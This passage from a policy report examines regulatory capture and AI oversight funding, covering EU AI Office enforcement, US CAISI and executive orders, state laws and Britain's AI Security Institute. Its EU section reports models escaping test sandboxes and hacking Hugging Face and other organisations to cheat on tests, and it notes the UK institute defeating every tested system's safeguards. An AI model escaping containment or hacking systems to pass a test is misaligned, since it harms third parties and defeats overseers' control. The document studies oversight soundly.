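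A developer that wins an exemption from a law doesn't need to influence how the regulator enforces it, however the regulator is funded. But once rules exist, their enforcement may be easier to influence than the law itself. Rival companies and campaigners can read a bill and object to it, whereas a regulator often discusses a suspected breach with one company in private.

Lambert found that American banks that lobbied were less likely to face severe enforcement action, but there is no equivalent finding for AI. Researchers would need a regulator that had investigated enough developers to compare those that lobbied heavily with those that did not. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so researchers may never have enough cases for a statistical study and would have to rely on records of individual decisions.

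### Knowledge the state lacks

Contact with companies also teaches officials things they could not easily learn elsewhere. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable for this reason, though they left its benefits out of their study. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange was represented by former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. These representatives gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. An official who refused to meet them would have avoided the company's influence but also missed the helpful information.

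Companies have also paid for staff with technical backgrounds to work in Congress. The same former staffer thought their expertise sometimes made offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff may have been protecting the industry, or they may have recognised proposals that would not work. Their advice would be easier to trust if taxpayers had paid for it, though a publicly paid engineer who hoped to join a developer later could have a similar bias.

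### When safety rules help incumbents

Strict rules can also help established companies, as Peltzman observed of American drug trials. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which attributes AI's vulnerability to capture to three conditions: innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated. These conditions affect safety rules as much as other rules.

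A safety rule can favour large companies because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose a required assessment costs €20 million per model. That is 0.1% of annual sales for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, which may give up or sell itself to the larger company. An established developer may not face any new cost. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that they need not spend more while their competitors have to catch up.

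Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One expert dismissed regulatory barriers to entry because training runs that cost billions of dollars already keep newcomers out. Another thought companies were not yet trying to create such barriers because they had not made AI a commercial success. That second reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to protect. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* ranks them among the most highly valued start-ups in history.

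Legislators can limit the harm to small companies by applying the strictest rules only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold. But Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to raise the EU's threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced, which can exempt large developers as well as start-ups.

Some companies that accuse incumbents of capturing regulators stand to benefit from the accusation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such companies and give the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Its founders are also among the political donors that Campaign Legal Center names. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence that a particular rule keeps competitors out without making anyone safer.

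Groups outside the AI industry might also want strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. These groups could press a central regulator to restrict AI for their own benefit, and tax funding would not prevent this either.

### How close the studies come to proof

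None of these studies proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, and most had more modest aims. They show most clearly that companies act to influence policy, which the lobbying disclosures put beyond doubt, but offer much weaker evidence of what the public interest required. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but there was little agreement on the other goals. No study measured how far a policy had moved towards what the industry wanted, or how much of that movement the industry had caused.

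The EU's AI Act may offer the best chance of proving that industry influenced AI policy. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded from them that technology companies had weakened safety obligations in EU rules and won exemptions for some of their main AI products.

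This is stronger evidence than a count of news articles because it links named companies to particular provisions, but it doesn't show that the companies caused the changes. Interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests, and a government that wanted a successful domestic AI company might have sought an exemption without any lobbying. Researchers could test whether lobbying caused the changes by comparing successive drafts of the law with companies' submissions and records of meetings, and by checking which changes governments had requested before the companies did.

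## The EU AI Office in its first months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies since 2 August 2026, whatever influence they had on its wording. Enforcement is the job of the Commission's taxpayer-funded AI Office, which has binding powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The Office is therefore the main current test of a publicly funded AI regulator. Four months is long enough to see how it opens cases, but too short to see how they end.

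### What the Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate in steps. The Office can first require a developer to hand over documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and summaries of its training data. If doubts remain, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and the developer has to give them access, including to source code. It can then order the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. In the extreme case, it can restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

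The Office can also begin an evaluation when its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example through cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or orders changes. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Legal force matters because the OTS spent years accepting promises from Washington Mutual that nobody enforced. Christoph expects developers to draw their own conclusions if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances.

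The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that withholds documents or refuses access risks the same maximum as one that breaks the safety rules, so it can't lower its maximum fine by keeping information from the Office.

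Regulation was deliberately light for the first year, which gave developers time to prepare. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until this August. Just before the duties began, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. The Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that signed and to send more questions to those that didn't. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the Office very cooperative in the year before enforcement began.

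### Money and staff

The EU budget funds the AI Office, and comes largely from national governments' contributions and customs duties. The European Parliament and the member states agree the budget every year within a seven-year spending plan. This is close to an appropriation, although the plan gives some protection against sudden cuts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which Britain's equivalent institute started. At least two of the Office's staff had left for the British institute within a year.

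Reports of the Office's size differ because they count different things. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the fullest figures, which came from a Commission official: 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The much-repeated figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and covers only the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the AI safety team counted at a slightly different time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. About 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff can therefore examine a frontier model.

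The Commission wants 38 more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) described them as if they were already joining, but Soares found that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Outside groups want a much larger increase. The think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to a Czech account, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That is roughly four times the 40 or so specialists in the safety unit, which is the right baseline rather than the whole Office's staff of 145.

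Forty people may be too few for the AI Office, which has to cover every advanced model on the European market. The FAA had about that many supervising Boeing's certification unit alone, and they missed the problems with MCAS. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and American bank supervision suggests that experience matters more than the number of staff. The Office would struggle even with 160 posts if it lost its engineers to London.

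The Office also has two jobs, which the European Commission's *European AI Office* describes as supporting the development and adoption of trustworthy AI and protecting people against risks. Its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, is supposed to help with innovation and adoption as well as model testing. The conflict is milder than the one at the MMS, since the Office collects no royalties from the industry. But Virkkunen's portfolio is "technological sovereignty", and a commissioner who wants Europe to have its own AI companies has a reason to worry about burdening them.

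### From the first questions to planned investigations

The incidents that became the Office's first big cases happened before it could penalise anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

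Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and a small regulator depends on these reports because it can't watch every test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also escaped a test earlier, in May, and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, and that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed the required report.

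According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), when the Office's powers began on 2 August, it opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, a complaints tool for the public and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could prove the most valuable, because employees can know about a problem long before the regulator does. Members of Boeing's certification unit knew about the alarming simulator test years before the FAA did.

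Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. It asked how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release. Mätzler notes that developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about systemic risk. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

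Asking every significant developer at once was a good way to begin because it gives the Office a baseline before anything goes wrong, and no company can take the questions as a sign that it is under suspicion. It also contradicts AI Founders' prediction that such a small team would act mainly on complaints. But the answers are still the companies' own descriptions of themselves. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said the requests were a necessary first step but would not be enough on their own.

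The Office then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It sent the requests in October, more than two months after the companies' disclosures, to get more detail on the breaches and find out whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

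On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had fined nobody under these powers, and there was no public sign that it had used its power to evaluate a model.

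### Does the law reach a model in testing?

The companies may have a defence under Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. If the exclusion covers them, the Office would have no case, even with more staff and money.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had reached no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation, centred on the moment a company puts something on the market. A developer could argue that it had no duties for a model it had not yet released. The Commission, however, told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On that view, the developer would have breached the Act by failing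 to assess the risks of internal testing, and the hack would be the evidence of that failure.

The Commission seems to have already committed itself to the view that at least some of the Act's duties apply to accidents in testing, since it apparently believes OpenAI had to report the escape in May. The Act also says that its exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase was written for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, but a court might find it odd to treat an attack on a real company as pure research. The research defence would be even weaker for any model already on sale in Europe at the time.

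Timing could cause a second dispute. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. The Commission may find it easier to penalise a misleading answer to its October questions than the original escape.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a more practical problem with the Office's power to recall a model. A developer can say that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another, which leaves the Office nothing to recall. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the problem. Such a requirement would regulate how companies run tests, which is where the danger appeared.

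### Unready national authorities

The Office is responsible for general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules for other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these authorities were not ready. Member states were supposed to set up a single point of contact by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to Yicai's account of a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

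The EU has postponed most of the work that this would have delayed. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU laws already regulate (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The postponement keeps the national authorities from failing immediately, but it also removes a reason for them to hurry.

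Besides models, the AI Office now polices AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI systems inside very large online platforms. The detailed procedures for these cases were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection of people who give the Commission information. If the extra cases draw staff away from frontier models, the Office will have less capacity to oversee those models than its headcount suggests.

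### The fee that platforms pay

The Commission already charges some technology companies for their own supervision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, imposes an annual fee on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what it will spend on supervising them and divides the bill according to their number of users. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. In simplified form, for a company with one such service,

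$$F_i = \min\left(C \times \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\; 0.0005 \times N_i\right)$$

where *F* is the company's fee, *C* the Commission's total cost, *u* the average number of monthly users in the EU and *N* the company's net income.

If supervision costs €50 million and a company has a fifth of all users, its share is €10 million. But if its profit was only €4 billion, its fee is capped at €2 million, and companies still below their own caps cover the rest. A company that made a loss pays nothing. Meta objected that profitable companies end up paying for the supervision of unprofitable ones. The same flaw would be worse in AI, where a developer can be both very dangerous and very unprofitable.

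Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a kind of regulation that Parliament or the member states can block. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and it kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The case supports Olson's logic, since a few companies with large bills had strong reason to contest them. It also shows that a levy can survive such a challenge if its legal basis is sound.

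The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no supervisory fee. It mentions charges for advice from the Scientific Panel's experts, but national governments would pay those. Google and Meta therefore pay the Commission for supervising their platforms but not for supervising their AI models.

The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the DSA, which are funded differently, but the two laws differ in too many other ways to provide the comparison that the statistical studies lacked. The Commission's DSA team had more staff, and could draw on experience of competition cases. Still, fees did not bring quick penalties. The Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, in December 2023 and did not impose a fine in it until December 2025.

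### Slow regulator or ordinary start?

The case against the Office is that it was late and timid. It learned of a major incident from a company blog post, let developers hand over documents voluntarily before it compelled them to, and took until October to ask formal questions about events that the companies had disclosed in July. It has about 40 specialists, so it can't easily examine many models at once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed a letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

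Political pressure is another reason for suspicion. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier AI developers are also American. The Office is part of the Commission and has no independent board to protect it if the Commission's leaders decide that avoiding a trade dispute matters more than enforcement. But the Google fine is evidence that they were willing to risk such a dispute.

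The dates mostly support the more charitable explanation of the AI Office's pace. The Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. If it opens formal investigations in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, much as the Commission did with X under the DSA. A careful regulator also has good reason to establish the facts before starting a case that depends on an untested exemption, because losing would weaken every later case. The strongest counterargument is that the Office had a year to prepare, with the duties already in force, and should have moved faster. Even so, everything it has done so far can be readily explained without capture or a policy of leniency. Concern about its shortage of specialists is better supported.

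The Office's use of its power to evaluate models would be a better sign of its rigour than whether it imposes a fine in the next year, since even a vigorous case could take longer than that. A regulator that only reads companies' documents is in the same position as Gujarat's board before the audit reform. If the Office never tests a frontier model itself, either it lacks the people or its leaders don't want to know the answer. Staffing figures could help separate those explanations. If the EU budget pays for the 38 new posts and they stay empty, the problem is pay and recruitment. If Parliament or the member states refuse the money, politicians have underfunded the Office. If the Office fills the posts and still evaluates nothing, leniency is the most likely cause.

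The next escape will also be a good test of whether the developer tells the Office within days, and of what happens if it doesn't. A company that can skip a report without being penalized has little reason to file one, however large the maximum fine.

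## Public AI oversight in the United States and the United Kingdom

The American and British governments also use taxes to fund AI testing, but neither gives its testers the binding powers that the EU AI Office has. Developers can refuse to show the testers a model, and the testers can't order developers to change one. Both governments chose this arrangement openly, so much of the apparent weakness in their oversight is deliberate.

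### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models for national security risks, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and it studies Chinese models. It can't write binding rules or fine a company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

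Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million. Either figure is less than 1% of what Congress gave NIST that year. Britain spends about eight times as much on its equivalent of CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

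The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The increase suggests that the administration does not plan to underfund the centre. But Gates and Szakal's summary of the request puts faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors ahead of testing as aims for the new money. CAISI therefore has to both promote American AI and find its faults, a conflict much like the EU AI Office's.

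CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It had still not resumed in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

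ABC News reported that critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The account of the new reporting line relies on anonymous sources, and no one has shown that officials changed a finding. There is stronger evidence that publication has ended, which probably matters more because outsiders can no longer tell if officials change a finding.

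OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that companies don't always want a weak overseer, although CAISI poses little threat to them because it can't punish anyone. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

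### Voluntary review before release

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 revived safety review but made it voluntary, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is only half right to describe it as completing a full circle.

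The change of mind followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. The industry and others in the White House resisted the idea. The administration planned to sign a milder order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but withdrew it at the last minute.

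The version that Trump signed has three main steps, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). First, several agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence, and it sets no penalty for developers that don't take part.

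The withdrawn draft reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days of access, 60 more than the final order. CSIS sees the delay and the shorter period as signs that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the White House. That view has some support, since executives opposed the draft and the final text moved in their direction. But Trump had also reportedly worried that the draft would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, and he may have cut the period for that reason. The executives also gained fairly little, because both versions were voluntary and companies could have refused the extra days anyway. CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, because the main developers were already letting CAISI test their models.

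The review is also secret. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to publish the review's standards and procedures (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some details, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller ones.

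The secrecy also makes it easier for officials to keep quiet about what they find, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. The NSA has expertise and no obvious wish to please AI companies, which should help, but its test covers only cyberattacks. Congress also can't judge from published results whether the agencies found a danger and let it pass.

The administration could still be severe with developers when it wanted to. In 2026 it placed export controls on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and put pressure on OpenAI, but later ended both. Export controls let the government decide which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, so the administration could restrict a frontier model without a new AI law. But they are a poor substitute for a regulator, because Congress designed them to keep technology away from foreign rivals, not to set a safety standard that developers can meet. Companies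 also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House if their future depends on officials who can impose and lift restrictions at short notice.

### The September accord

The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models, but the draft had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

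On 29 September Trump signed two documents that are easy to confuse. One was an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It left the legal definition of AI unchanged for the time being and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explained. The other was a two-page agreement with companies, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four steps that companies training and deploying frontier models should take:

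- run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all this work and receive the auditors' reports.

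The accord created no legal duty and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

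The third step is the most promising in theory, but each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the audit experiment. The accord has none of the safeguards that made the auditors in that experiment more honest. The internal team could withhold problems, as Boeing's certification unit did, unless it trusts the board committee enough to report them.

New evidence emerged both for and against trusting companies to police themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face.

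Also on 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 shows what mandatory reviews could involve. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part.

After the accord, on 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control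 of models themselves, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed dates. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. But the companies would still be free to keep the auditors' findings private, and they face no fine for missing a deadline.

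### The president's power to dismiss regulators

If Congress creates an AI regulator with binding powers, making that regulator independent of the president will be harder than before. For most of the last century, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after President Roosevelt removed an FTC commissioner over policy differences.

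*Trump v. Slaughter* began at the same agency in March 2025, when Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of misconduct. The case expanded presidents' power to remove the heads of agencies that Congress had tried to protect. The Court had already indicated in 2025 that the Federal Reserve was a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator could hardly claim the same history.

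A fixed term of office would therefore be weak protection for the head of an AI regulator, whoever paid for the agency. The NRC and the CFPB had already shown how quickly a president can redirect an agency that doesn't depend on general taxes. In terms of Laffont and Tirole's condition, an agency's head would still have a job to lose even if Congress made the agency's budget completely secure. A developer that couldn't influence the regulator might try to influence the president instead.

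There is a respectable case for letting the president replace the heads of regulators. Regulators make decisions that affect millions of people, and an elected president at least has to answer for them. A new president who wanted stricter oversight could also replace a lenient head at once. But this power makes regulation less stable. Developers plan years ahead, and they have less reason to invest in meeting strict rules if they expect the next president to drop them.

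Congress could still limit a president's influence in other ways, such as requiring the regulator to test certain models and publish the results, and giving several agencies access to the same evidence. A president can replace the person who carries out these duties but cannot repeal them without Congress.

### State laws in California and New York

Two states have passed AI laws that go further than the federal government has. Both laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

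| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
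| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who pays | State taxpayers | Large developers, through charges for the new office's costs |

In California, developers send incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Neither state tests models or requires an outside audit. The laws mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk and then follow what they wrote. This improves on the White House accord because a developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty. But developers write their own frameworks, so they have some reason to promise little.

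The penalties are small for companies of this size. By Becker's rule, a $1 million fine would not deter a developer from skipping an expensive safety test. Bad publicity may worry developers more, and mandatory incident reports could expose problems that lead to larger claims. Duball reports, for example, that lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI in California under the state's computer fraud law after the Hugging Face incident.

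New York's approach is closer to conventional regulation, since it has a permanent office and a source of income. The Department of Financial Services already charges the banks and insurers it supervises, and the act extends that method to AI. The law has not yet taken effect, so it is too early to say whether the charges will affect the office's behaviour.

*Trump v. Slaughter* makes state enforcement relatively more valuable because a president can't dismiss a state attorney general. However, the federal government can still attack the state laws themselves. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override them. If Congress overrides these laws without replacing them, developers in the United States will have few binding safety duties specific to AI.

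### Britain's existing regulators

Britain has no general AI regulator. In 2023 the government published five principles for AI, including safety, fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, while the data protection regulator deals with the misuse of personal information. The government called this approach "pro-innovation" and at first chose not to write the principles into law.

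Relying on existing regulators lets officials start work without waiting for Parliament, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) knows much more about lending than a new AI agency would. The main gap is that the FCA doesn't supervise the developers that train AI models. It can stop a bank from using a model badly, but a dangerous capability may have nothing to do with banking.

These regulators also have different sources of funding. Like the FCA, the data protection regulator gets most of its money from fees, which are paid by organisations that handle personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which watches for abuses of power by technology companies, gets most of its money from taxes. Ministers have asked all of them to support economic growth. In January 2025 the government pushed out the CMA's chairman and made a former head of Amazon's British business the interim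 chairman. This was much quicker than changing the CMA's budget or powers would have been.

### The AI Security Institute

The British body most like CAISI is the AI Security Institute, which the government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says its funding is £66 million a year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, well above most civil service pay but far below what frontier developers offer. The pay probably helps explain why it has attracted staff from the EU AI Office.

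The institute tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, often before release. It also tries to defeat the safeguards that developers build into them. In a December 2025 report, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The safeguards had improved, though. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is useful public evidence of a kind that CAISI has stopped providing, and it suggests that a government can hire people who understand frontier models.

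But the institute depends on developers' consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access, and a developer that dislikes its methods can limit or withdraw that access. The institute can recommend a fix but can't require one or delay a release. Companies' goodwill therefore matters to the institute even though they don't fund it. In the extended form of Laffont and Tirole's condition, a tester that offends a company may lose access rather than income.

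Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim more cautiously. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. In the meantime, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security.

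The government also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to explore using their AI in public services and, in some cases, to encourage investment in Britain. These agreements give the government a reason to avoid disputes with the companies its institute tests, and tax funding does not remove that reason. There is no good evidence that the agreements delayed the bill.

### The case for a light touch

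The Trump administration has been open about preferring light regulation. The June order credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When the administration unveiled the accord, the vice president praised the administration's practice of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Companies may have encouraged this view, and they have spent heavily on lobbying and elections. But Trump has defended it publicly, so the evidence for a deliberate policy is much stronger than the evidence for regulatory capture.

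His main reason is competition with China. He thinks the race will have only one winner and that American companies are ahead. This is a serious argument against rules that would stop developers from building better models, but a weaker one against testing. Even under the withdrawn draft, the government would have had a model for at most 90 days before its release to trusted partners, and the developer could have run its own tests in the same period. A model that hacks other organisations by accident could also harm America's position.

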